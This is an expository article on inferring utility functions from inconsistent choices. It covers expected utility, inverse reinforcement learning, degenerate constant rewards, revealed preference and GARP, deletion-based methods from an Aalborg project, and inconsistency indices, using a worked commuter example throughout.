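# Inferring a utility function from noisy or inconsistent choices

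## What does it take to infer a utility function from choices?

Inferring a utility function means working backwards from the recorded choices of a person or system, the decision-maker, to how much they value the options they had. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. Economists have estimated such functions since the 1970s, and computer scientists took up a version of the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. Decision analysts, who build formal models of hard decisions, need utilities to work out which course of action to recommend. All three groups find that people's choices contradict one another. A method that requires perfect consistency may then return only a trivial utility function, which gives every outcome the same value.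 The main remedy is to treat some of the choices as random departures from a true utility function.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

Decision theory starts from outcomes, the ways things can turn out that matter to the decision-maker. A lottery is an option that leads to one of several outcomes with stated probabilities, and a sure thing is a lottery with a single prize. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

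EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Choices among guaranteed outcomes show only an order of preference. Any numbers in the right order describe these choices equally well, so averages of the numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second lottery's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

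Choices among lotteries let us infer the relative distances between utilities. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is worth 0.75; if they are worth 1 and 5, Bangkok is worth 4.

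The choices fit both scales equally well. If we replace u with au + c, where a is greater than zero, the expected utility of every lottery becomes a·EU + c, because the probabilities add up to one. The ranking of lotteries stays the same. Choices therefore don't determine the unit or zero point of utility, much as the facts about heat don't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. We also can't use choices to compare one person's 0.75 with another's without further assumptions.

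In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an expected-utility function can represent a decision-maker's preferences over lotteries if and only if those preferences meet four conditions. The decision-maker must be able to rank every pair of lotteries. The ranking must be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one must be exactly as good as some gamble on those two. Finally, the parts that two lotteries share must not affect which one is preferred.

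A commuter's daily choice between a bus and a train has the same structure as the choice of holiday. The bus gives a certain, middling outcome worth m. The train gives the best outcome (worth b) with probability p and the worst (worth w) otherwise, so its expected utility is pb + (1 − p)w. Since the unit and the zero point are free, we can set b = 1 and w = 0, which reduces the train's expected utility to p. A perfect maximiser takes the train exactly when p exceeds m, so m is the only unknown in her utility function.

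Her choices reveal more about m because the train is a gamble. If it always ran well, she would take it every day, and an observer would learn only that m is below 1. *Uncertain decisions facilitate better preference learning* argues that, in general, choices under uncertainty make preferences easier to learn. In one of its examples, someone decides whether to convict a defendant on incomplete evidence, and an observer can work out from this how that person trades off convicting the innocent against letting the guilty go free.

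### What a method has to assume

Besides a record of choices, every method for inferring a utility function needs a description of the options, an account of what the decision-maker believed, and a rule that links utility to choice. Errors in any of these three tend to cause errors in the inferred utility.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a shopping example to illustrate why a robot inferring preferences needs to know which options a person considered. A supermarket stocks two packets of peanuts: an expensive one in flashy packaging, and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper weighed up both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The choice was sensible given what the shopper saw, and the robot goes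 wrong only because it includes a packet the shopper didn't notice. In the worst cases that Freedman and colleagues construct, the robot believes the opposite of what it should.

Beliefs raise a harder problem, because a difference in beliefs can explain the same choice as a difference in utilities. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on a morning when the train company puts p at 0.5. If she believes the company, m is at least 0.5, but m might be only 0.35 if she thinks the true chance is 0.3. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that many combinations of preferences and expectations may fit the same observed choices, so researchers commonly assume particular expectations. He would prefer that they ask people for their subjective probabilities.

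Some of this ambiguity remains even with a very rich set of choices. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state of the world by the utility of the outcome in that state. An observer can therefore halve the probability of one state, double the utility of every outcome in it, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and predict exactly the same choices. The usual solution is to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) stresses that no ordinary choice can confirm this assumption. The assumption doesn't affect predictions of which insurance someone will buy, since all the rival pairs of beliefs and utilities give the same forecast, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the buyer believes or values. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, take the simplest approach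 and treat the decision-maker's probabilities as known. The commuter example does the same, since the company posts p every morning and she believes it.

The simplest rule linking utility to choice is that the decision-maker always picks the option with the highest expected utility. A utility function rationalises a set of choices if each choice maximises expected utility under that function. Other rules are probabilistic. Under Boltzmann rationality, for example, better options are more likely to be chosen, but never certain to be. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the related causal entropy maximisation as the most common rules in their field. They add that the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

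The same problem arises when the decision-maker is a machine. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies language models in games where private gain conflicts with the common good. A model may cooperate in such a game out of concern for the other player, because it expects something in return, or because it wrongly predicts what the other player will do. The paper therefore estimates two sets of numbers together. One describes the model's preferences, and the other describes how those preferences turn into moves: how far ahead the model plans, how reliably it picks the option it rates highest, and how prone it is to repeat its last move. Even with the preferences held fixed, the value of a move can still depend on what the analyst assumes about planning and about the partner.

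### Two ways to write down a decision problem

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph with three kinds of node: chance nodes for random events, decision nodes for choices, and value nodes for consequences (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026, *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*). Arrows into a decision node come from what the decision-maker knows when choosing, arrows into a chance node from what affects the event's probabilities, and arrows into a value node from what the utility depends on. In the commuter's diagram, arrows run from the posted p to her decision and to the event "the train runs well", and from both of those to the value node. A policy for a decision assigns an option to everything the decision-maker might know at that point; hers assigns bus or train to each value of p. A strategy is a set of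 policies, one for each decision. Solving the diagram means finding the strategy with the highest expected utility, and inferring utilities means working back from an observed strategy to the numbers in the value nodes. When Nielsen and Jensen (2004) took up that task in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, several methods already existed for learning a diagram's probabilities from data, but computer scientists had paid little attention to learning its utilities.

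A Markov decision process suits problems in which one choice changes the situation for the next. The commuter would need one if arriving late today made arriving late tomorrow more costly. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward function r(s, a), which gives the utility of taking action a in state s. Rawat and Rust add a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The decision-maker aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. A policy here gives the probability of each action in every state. In general a single action is best in each state, so a perfect maximiser has no reason to randomise, but most of the policies that researchers estimate from real data are random. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering the reward function from behaviour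 in such a process. Ng and Russell set it out for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An influence diagram that repeats the same pattern every period can often be recast as a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker only partly observes the state.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Many methods give their answer as a set of probabilities, one for each candidate utility function. Ramachandran and Amir brought this approach to IRL in 2007. The prior is the probability of a candidate before any choices come in. The likelihood is the probability that the decision-maker would have made the observed choices if that candidate were the true one, and it comes from the rule that links utility to choice. Multiply the two for each candidate, rescale the results so that they add up to one, and the outcome is the posterior, the probability of each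 candidate in the light of the choices:

P(u | choices) ∝ P(choices | u) × P(u)

Suppose the commuter's m is 0.25, 0.55 or 0.75, each with a prior of one third, and she maximises perfectly. She takes the bus at p = 0.4. That choice has likelihood 0 under m = 0.25 and likelihood 1 under the other two values, so the posterior probabilities are 0, ½ and ½. She then takes the train at p = 0.6, which rules out m = 0.75 and leaves m = 0.55 with probability 1. A rule that allows for mistakes gives likelihoods between 0 and 1, so a single choice can make a value of m less probable without ruling it out.

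### The commuter's eight choices

An observer records the commuter on eight mornings, in this order:

| Morning | p | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | bus |
| 2 | 0.3 | bus |
| 3 | 0.4 | bus |
| 4 | 0.5 | bus |
| 5 | 0.6 | train |
| 6 | 0.7 | train |
| 7 | 0.8 | bus |
| 8 | 0.9 | train |

Her choices on the first six mornings are consistent with those of a perfect maximiser. She takes the bus when the train has a 0.5 probability of running well, which requires m to be at least 0.5, and she takes the train when that probability is 0.6, which requires m to be below 0.6. Any m in that range also accounts for the other four choices. On the seventh morning she takes the bus although the probability is 0.8. A maximiser would do that only if m were at least 0.8, so no single value of m explains all seven choices.

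No value of m rationalises all eight choices, because m would have to be both below 0.6 and at least 0.8. Allowing her to take either option when p equals m does not help, since her choice of the train at p = 0.6 still requires m to be no higher than 0.6. She never faced the same p twice, so the record lacks the most direct kind of contradiction, two different choices in the same situation. The choices conflict only because a single m has to account for every morning.

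### Why not settle for a prediction?

An observer could forecast the commuter's behaviour fairly well without a utility function, by expecting her to take the bus when p is at most 0.5 and the train when it is higher. But that rule doesn't help once the options change. Suppose a tram opens that gives the best outcome half the time and is otherwise as good as the bus. The record includes no tram choices, but if m is 0.55, the tram has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775, so she should prefer it to the bus every day and to the train whenever p is below 0.775.

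Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make the same case for robots in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy copied from an expert is tied to the conditions in which the expert demonstrated it, while a reward function can in principle carry over to new ones. How well it carries over is limited because demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine the reward. Abels and colleagues found some transfer in language models. A model of preferences and behaviour fitted to one game still helped predict play in others, but preferences measured with standard choice tasks did not consistently predict play. These findings bear on whether language models can act for the people they are supposed to represent.

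Judgements about welfare also need utilities. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much, so past data are little help in predicting what a cut would do. A team led by Gillingham estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. Rawat and Rust report the finding that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A forecast of car sales could not have shown that most citizens would be better off. Inferred utilities can also be used to give advice. In the largest application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on them improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

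An adviser also has to decide whether the commuter's choice on the seventh morning was a slip. An assistant that books her travel by imitating her past choices will sometimes put her on the bus when the train has an 80 percent chance of running well. If her choice was a slip, the assistant repeats it and leaves her worse off.

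## Why can a demand for perfect consistency leave only a trivial utility function?

No single value of m explains the commuter's first seven mornings when b is set to 1 and w to 0. This assumes that she would rather the train ran well than badly. If an observer drops that assumption and leaves b, m and w all free, some utilities do rationalise everything she did, but they all give the three outcomes the same value.

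### Each choice becomes an inequality

A method that demands perfect consistency turns each choice into a comparison of expected utilities. The option that the decision-maker took must be worth at least as much as any option they turned down. For the commuter, the two possible choices give:

Bus at p: m ≥ pb + (1 − p)w

Train at p: pb + (1 − p)w ≥ m

Hansen and colleagues work through an example with three outcomes, whose unknown utilities they call v₁, v₂ and v₃. The decision-maker picks an option that leads to these outcomes with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and turns down one with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Written as a strict inequality, the comparison is

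0.1v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃ > 0.4v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.4v₃

and moving everything to one side gives

−0.3v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃ > 0.

The chosen option makes the first outcome 0.3 less probable than the rejected option does, the second 0.2 more probable, and the third 0.1 more probable. Dividing these differences by 0.3 shows that the decision-maker prefers a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the second outcome and a 1/3 chance of the third to the first outcome for certain.

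The coefficients −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to zero, as they do for any pair of options. If the chosen option gives outcome i with probability qᵢ and the rejected one gives it with probability rᵢ, then the coefficient of vᵢ is qᵢ − rᵢ, and the coefficients add up to 1 − 1 = 0. If every outcome has the same utility k, the left-hand side is k times the sum of the coefficients, which is zero. The two options therefore tie, whatever their probabilities and whichever one the decision-maker chose.

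We can also treat the three utilities as the coordinates of a point in space. Each inequality then permits the points on one side of a plane, and that plane always contains the line on which v₁, v₂ and v₃ are equal. The constant utility functions therefore lie on the boundary of every constraint that a choice could produce. Hansen and colleagues prove this for influence diagrams in which the analyst knows what the decision-maker would do in every situation. If the diagram has several value nodes, whose numbers add up to the total utility, the coefficients sum to zero within each node. A utility function can then assign one constant to comfort and another to cost and still be trivial.

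### How the commuter's utilities collapse

Three of the commuter's choices are enough to leave only constants. She took the bus at p = 0.5, the train at p = 0.7 and the bus at p = 0.8:

m ≥ 0.5b + 0.5w

0.7b + 0.3w ≥ m

m ≥ 0.8b + 0.2w

The first two lines together give 0.7b + 0.3w ≥ 0.5b + 0.5w, so b ≥ w. The last two give 0.7b + 0.3w ≥ 0.8b + 0.2w, so b ≤ w. So b = w, and the train is worth b whatever its odds. The first line then becomes m ≥ b and the second becomes b ≥ m, which leaves b = m = w.

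A graph with b on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical axis shows the collapse. We can set w = 0 because the zero point of utility is arbitrary. Taking the bus at p permits the points on or above the line m = pb, which passes through the origin, and taking the train permits those on or below it. Her first six mornings leave a thin wedge to the right of the origin, between m = 0.5b and m = 0.6b. Moving outwards along any line from the origin within this wedge changes only the unit of utility. On the seventh morning she takes the bus at 0.8, which permits only points on or above m = 0.8b. The only such point in the wedge is the origin, where b, m and w are all zero.

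No two of the three choices conflict. The bus at 0.5 and the train at 0.7 fit an ordinary commuter whose m is 0.6. The train at 0.7 and the bus at 0.8 fit an unusual one who hopes for breakdowns, with w = 1, b = 0 and m = 0.25. The problem appears when all three are combined, counting the bus at 0.5 once, the train at 0.7 three times and the bus at 0.8 twice. Over these six choices, she takes three buses and turns down three. She also takes three trains with a 0.7 chance of running well, and turns down three whose chances (0.5, 0.8 and 0.8) average 0.7. Overall, the options she took offer the same chances of each outcome as those she refused, so the six gains in expected utility must add up to zero. If a utility function fits all three choices, none of these gains can be negative, so each is zero and all three choices are ties.

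In any group of choices that balance out in this way, a method that requires consistency has to treat each choice as a tie. Each independent tie narrows the set of possible utility functions, and with n outcomes it takes n − 1 of them to leave only constants. The commuter has three outcomes, and her choices supply two independent ties. A more obvious contradiction can rule out fewer utility functions than a subtle one. If she had taken the bus one morning at p = 0.6 and the train on another at the same p, the only tie would be m = 0.6b + 0.4w, which is still informative.

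Contradictory choices about travel also don't affect the commuter's utilities for tea and coffee. Nielsen and Jensen are therefore right to say that existing methods "may" identify only a trivial utility function if behaviour is inconsistent. The LessWrong wiki entry on utility extraction omits the "may", which makes the claim too strong. Still, many ties can accumulate in a long record of choices over a few outcomes.

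If the collapse is complete, so that b = m = w, the bus, the train and the new tram have equal utility every morning, and the function is useless to an adviser. It would also rationalise the reverse of her record, with bus and train swapped on every morning.

### Consistent choices also permit the zero reward

A constant utility function fits any set of choices, and when the choices contradict each other, it is the only one that does. It fits the commuter's first six mornings just as well as m = 0.55 does. Similarly, every policy in a Markov decision process is optimal if the reward is always zero, as *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell treat this as part of a wider problem they call degeneracy, where the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

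Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's conditions for the case where reward depends only on the state. For every state i and every action a that the policy does not take there,

Fₐᵢ · R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state. Fₐᵢ lists how much more discounted time the decision-maker can expect to spend in each state by following the policy than by taking action a once and then following the policy. Total discounted time is the same either way, so the entries of Fₐᵢ add up to zero, just as the differences in probability did. The permitted rewards form a flat-sided region, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a convex polytope. The constant rewards lie on all the boundaries that the choices create.

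A method has to pick one reward function from this region, and Ng and Russell pick one that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as clearly as possible. They use a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. It maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards that favours simple reward functions. The size of the rewards must also be capped, because doubling every reward doubles every gap. The zero reward has no gaps, so any reward function whose gaps outweigh its penalty scores higher.

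Later methods use a similar idea. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) maximises the gap between an expert and a policy known to be worse, such as a random one. A random policy is unlikely to be optimal unless every action has the same expected reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also compares its demonstrators with a poor baseline, and warns that without such a step a solver may return a degenerate reward, depending on how it breaks ties. Hansen and colleagues instead limit every utility to between 0 and 1, fit the largest possible sphere into the permitted region, and take its centre.

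These rules can give different values of m. On the commuter's first six mornings, the largest sphere gives an m of about 0.55, after rescaling so that b = 1 and w = 0. Adding up the gaps over the six mornings, as Ng and Russell do but without the penalty, gives 0.6, because she took the bus four times and the train twice. Both values rationalise all six choices, so the difference between them comes only from the selection rule.

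### Excluding the constant leaves no solution

A method can also exclude constant utilities outright. Hansen and colleagues make their inequalities strict for this purpose, since the trivial function satisfies every weak inequality only with equality and so fails every strict one. Komanduru and Honorio require every gap to be at least 1. Any reward function with positive gaps can be scaled up to meet this requirement, but the zero reward cannot. Setting b = 1 and w = 0 also works, because a constant function can't take both values.

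All three devices work when choices are consistent. When choices conflict, the devices rule out the trivial utility function but leave no other that fits. A utility function can fit the commuter's three choices only if they are all ties, and each device forbids either ties or the utilities that would produce them.

| Requirement | First six mornings | First seven mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak inequalities; b, m and w free | m is 50 to 60 percent of the way from w to b, or b = m = w | Only b = m = w |
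| Strict inequalities; b, m and w free | m is strictly between 50 and 60 percent of the way from w to b | No solution |
| Weak inequalities; b = 1 and w = 0 | m is from 0.5 to 0.6 | No solution |
| Weak inequalities, largest total gap; utilities from 0 to 1 | b = 1, m = 0.6, w = 0 | Only b = m = w, with a total gap of 0 |

Looking for the largest gap doesn't help with the seventh morning either, since all the remaining candidates have a gap of zero. The analyst can at least tell from a best gap of zero that the method has found nothing.

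Strict inequalities fail to exclude the constant in one situation. When some later choices are unobserved, an older method that Hansen and colleagues set out to improve on gives the chosen option its most favourable coefficients and the rejected option its least favourable ones. The coefficients can then add up to more than zero, so a positive constant satisfies even the strict inequality.

Komanduru and Honorio sort problems into three groups by the position of the vectors Fₐᵢ. In the first group, the vectors all lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin, and the observed policy is strictly optimal under infinitely many rewards. In the second, the vectors can all be on one side of such a surface only if at least one lies on it, so the policy can tie for optimal but can't be strictly optimal. In the third, the vectors surround the origin, and only the zero reward makes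 the policy optimal. Taken literally, this third group is empty, because any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal, but the classification makes sense if we count all constant rewards as zero.

Small estimation errors can change the result for the middle group. Suppose the commuter took both the bus and the train at p = 0.6, which gives a tie. If the analyst estimates p as 0.60 for the bus morning and 0.61 for the train morning, a narrow range of m makes both choices strictly optimal. If the two estimates are swapped, no m explains both choices. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that such problems would take infinitely many samples to solve. For strictly optimal policies, they derive a finite requirement on the order of (n²/β²) log(nk) samples, where n is the number of states and k is the number of actions. Here β is the size of the smallest gap, not the rationality parameter,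 and halving it quadruples the number of samples.

### The economists' version

Economists met the same difficulty in studying how shoppers choose goods given prices and a budget. A constant utility function fits every record of purchases, so without further assumptions, the idea that a shopper maximises utility has no testable consequences, as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains.

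The usual way to rule out a constant utility function is to assume local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any basket there is another that the shopper would like better. A constant utility function violates this assumption. The assumption also produces strict inequalities, so the analyst doesn't have to impose them. Suppose the shopper buys basket X when basket Y costs strictly less. Baskets very close to Y are then affordable too, and at least one of them is better than Y. She could have bought that one but took X, so X must be strictly better than Y. If Y costs exactly as much as X, her purchase shows only that X is at least as good.

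The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids these comparisons from forming a cycle if any of them is strict. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2 in the first week, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for £5. Two apples and one loaf would have cost £4. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys two apples and one loaf for £5, when her first basket would have cost £4. Each week she passed over the cheaper basket, so her choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which violates GARP.

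Clearly, a shopper who maximises a utility function that rises with the amount of each good will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises all of it. The proof looks for a utility number uₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value to the shopper of another pound at that point, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

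uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

Such numbers exist exactly when GARP holds, and linear programming can find them. Each purchase t then limits the utility of any basket x to at most uₜ + λₜ(cost of x at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t). Setting the utility of x to the lowest of these limits gives a function that rationalises the data.

Requiring λₜ to be positive has the same role as a strict inequality. For the shopper with the apples and loaves, the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0. If we allow the λs to be zero, both must be zero and u₁ = u₂, which means she is indifferent and money is worth nothing to her. If we require them to be positive, there is no solution. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*,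 use inequalities of this form to infer the goals of a network of radars from their signals. They find that noise in the measured signals makes it likely that no utility functions fit, even if the radars are optimising, so they look for functions that come close to fitting.

Non-satiation needs goods that come in small quantities. If every good comes only in whole units, there may be no better basket close by, and Dziewulski and colleagues report that a perfect maximiser can then violate GARP. One divisible good, even an unobserved one, is enough to restore the result. The commuter has no such good, but she faces lotteries, and the survey describes a version of GARP for lotteries that uses a ranking supplied by the analyst. The natural ranking here places a train with better odds higher. She took the bus over the train at 0.8, the train at 0.8 is strictly better than the train at 0.7, and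 she took the train at 0.7 over the bus, which completes a circle with a strict step. This circle needs only two of her choices, because the assumption that b is greater than w replaces her bus ride at 0.5.

### Utility functions that fit anything

Describing the outcomes more finely removes the contradiction. Suppose a bus ride on the seventh morning counts as a different outcome from a bus ride on any other morning, with a utility of 0.85 instead of 0.55. With b = 1 and w = 0, each of the commuter's eight choices is then strictly best. This function is far from constant, and requiring strict inequalities or margins does not exclude it. But it cannot predict the choice on the ninth morning, because a bus ride that day is yet another outcome, whose utility the analyst can choose afterwards.

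The same trick works for any deterministic policy in a Markov decision process. If the reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action, the policy is strictly optimal. People who say that all behaviour maximises some utility function are right in this sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires preferences to meet four conditions, doesn't contradict them, because it takes the outcomes as given, whereas here the analyst invents them after seeing the behaviour.

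Describing outcomes too coarsely can leave only a trivial reward function. Suppose a tenant can move between two towns each year but always stays in whichever town they are already in. If reward depends only on the town, staying in the first shows that it is at least as good as the second, and staying in the second shows the reverse. The towns must then be equally good, so the reward function is trivial even though the tenant's behaviour is completely regular. If the reward can also depend on the action, a penalty for moving explains the behaviour.

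A finer description is useful if it applies again. Perhaps it rained on the seventh morning. An observer who separates wet bus rides from dry ones can put m at 0.8 or more in the rain and between 0.5 and 0.6 otherwise, and expect her to take the bus on the next wet day when p is 0.7. If she doesn't, the explanation fails. Hansen and colleagues give the related example of a footballer who plays defensively to save his strength and becomes more aggressive as he gets fitter. His preferences seem to change to an observer whose model leaves out fitness. Hansen and colleagues suggest that all such changes may come from incomplete models, but add that a model that included every relevant cause could be too large to use.

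## Can contradictions be handled by dropping or relaxing some choices?

If rain doesn't explain the commuter's seventh morning, an observer can stop trying to explain every choice. The observer can do this without a probability model, either by dropping some of the choices or by allowing her to fall short of the best option by a limited amount. Both methods produce a usable utility function, but with b = 1 and w = 0, the value of m inferred from her eight mornings can be as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.9, depending on the rule.

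### Which choice to delete

If the observer drops the newest conflicting choice, the bus ride at p = 0.8 on the seventh morning, m stays between 0.5 and 0.6, which also fits the train ride at 0.9 on the eighth morning. If the observer instead drops the oldest choices until the conflict disappears, this removes the train rides at 0.6 and 0.7, and the last two mornings then put m between 0.8 and 0.9. When p is 0.7, an adviser would recommend the train using the first range and the bus using the second.

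Each rule depends on an unstated assumption about why she contradicted herself. Dropping the newest choice makes sense if her preferences are stable and the seventh morning was a slip, while dropping the oldest makes sense if her preferences have changed. The eight choices don't show which is true, but later ones might. If she took the train at 0.7 next week, that would be evidence against a lasting change.

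Deleting the oldest choices also works badly if b and w are free. On the seventh morning, the conflict disappears once the observer deletes the four early bus rides, because the remaining three choices fit someone who hopes for breakdowns. The observer would believe that she hopes for breakdowns until she took the train at 0.9 the next day.

### The Aalborg methods

Hansen and colleagues tested deletion rules in a student project at Aalborg University. Thomas Nielsen, who wrote the paper on inconsistent behaviour with Jensen, supervised the project. It compares three methods for influence diagrams: FLUF ("FLUF Learning Utility Function"), which the students had developed a year earlier, and two new methods, Utility Iteration and Imputing by Comparison.

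All three methods choose the utilities at the centre of the largest sphere that satisfies the inequalities, which linear programming can find. If an inequality has the form c · v > 0, the distance from a point v to its boundary is c · v / ‖c‖, where ‖c‖ is the length of the vector c. A sphere of radius r around v therefore fits if

c · v − r‖c‖ ≥ 0

for every inequality, and if every utility is between r and 1 − r. The coefficients c are known, so these conditions are linear in v and r, and the programme makes r as large as possible. For the single inequality −0.3v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃ > 0, the centre is about (0.31, 0.69, 0.69) and the radius is 0.31. If the largest possible radius is zero, the choices conflict.

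When a diagram contains several decisions in sequence, the value of an early option depends on what the decision-maker would do later, including in situations the observer has never seen. FLUF handles this difficulty by relaxing the inequality for the early decision so that it never excludes the true utilities. It works out the most favourable later choice separately for each outcome, so the same unseen decision can go one way in the calculation for v₁ and another way for v₂, which is impossible for a real decision-maker.

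The relaxed region therefore includes utility functions that don't fit the data. In one of the project's examples, the utilities (0, 1, 0) satisfy all of FLUF's inequalities, yet they give the observed first choice an expected utility of 0.475 and the rejected one 0.61. Hansen and colleagues also measured the overall effect using a simulated decision-maker with fixed preferences. In 30 runs of 200 observations each, FLUF reproduced both decisions in only about 80 percent of the cases it had already seen. The simulated choices contained no contradictions, so an exact method would have reproduced all of them.

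The newer methods fill in the unseen decisions instead. Utility Iteration starts with the last decision in the sequence, which needs no guesses about later ones, and finds a temporary utility function. It uses this function to predict the missing choices, adds the inequalities from one more observation, and updates the function. Imputing by Comparison picks the option whose probabilities over the relevant outcomes are closest to those of some choice already observed. In the project's worked example, the two methods fill the same gap with opposite choices. A wrong guess can conflict with a real observation even when the decision-maker is perfectly consistent.

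The project distinguishes three sources of conflict: drift, in which utilities change gradually; fluctuation, in which they change suddenly; and noise, an error from outside the model, such as a faulty sensor reading, which doesn't change the utilities. For drift and fluctuation, the methods delete the oldest observations or constraints until the permitted region has some volume again. An alternative is to weaken each inequality as it ages, for example by removing a tenth of its negative coefficients with every new observation, so that after ten observations it excludes nothing.

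To handle noise, the imputing methods remove one observation at a time, putting it back if the conflict remains. They try the oldest observation first for a set number of conflicts, and the newest first after that. On the commuter's seventh morning, both orders remove the bus ride at 0.8, because removing either train ride alone leaves the other in conflict with it. If she had taken the train only once before, the oldest-first search would have removed that train ride instead.

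In the main experiments, each method was tested on 10 runs of 200 observations from a simulated decision-maker who made two decisions in sequence. The methods kept at most the newest 100 observations. The first decision was harder to predict because its value depended on the second. The table shows roughly how often each method predicted the first decision correctly, with more weight given to common situations.

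| Simulated preferences | FLUF | The two imputing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | 97% or more after about 35 observations |
| Drifting steadily in one direction | 60% | 80% |
| Drifting at random without limits | 60% | 80% |
| Drifting within 20% of their starting values | 70% | 70% |

After a single sudden change, the accuracy of all three methods on this decision fell to about 65 percent, then recovered to 99 percent within 30 observations. In the noise experiment, each observation had a 5 percent chance of having three of the diagram's variables set to random values. The imputing methods still reached about 99 percent. When Utility Iteration deleted whichever observation exposed a conflict, its accuracy varied between 95 and 99 percent, so the special rule for noise improved accuracy only modestly.

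These results are better evidence for filling in missing decisions than for relaxing inequalities. They are weaker evidence for the deletion rules, because the students chose each rule to suit the kind of change they were simulating. The rules were also wasteful under drift, when the methods kept only about 10 observations on average, compared with about 75 when preferences were fixed. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of noise and drift would be harder. They suggest blaming new observations until conflicts exceed the expected rate of noise, and blaming old ones after that. But this requires an estimate of how often errors occur, which is already part of a probability model.

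### Measuring how inconsistent the choices are

Economists have developed indices that measure how far a set of choices is from consistency. Some also identify the utility function or ranking that best fits the choices.

Sydney Afriat, whose theorem gives the test for consistent purchases, proposed an efficiency index in 1973. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes it as the largest number e between 0 and 1 that makes the purchases consistent when only a fraction e of each budget counts. A purchase then shows a preference over another basket only if that basket cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The shopper with the apples and loaves spent £5 each week and passed over a basket that cost £4. Her contradiction disappears once e falls to 0.8, so that is her index. We can read the other 20 percent as the share of her budget that she wasted.

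Hal Varian's version allows a different e for each purchase. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) defines it as the highest possible average of these values. The shopper's average is 0.9, because only one of her two weeks needs to be relaxed. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest fraction of the choices that are consistent with each other, which for her is one half.

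The commuter has no budget, but the Houtman–Maks index still applies. We can find it by counting how many of her eight choices each value of m explains:

| m | Choices explained | Choices left over |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | 7 | Bus at 0.8 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.7 | 6 | Train at 0.6, bus at 0.8 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.8 | 5 | Train at 0.6 and 0.7, bus at 0.8 |
| Between 0.8 and 0.9 | 6 | Train at 0.6 and 0.7 |

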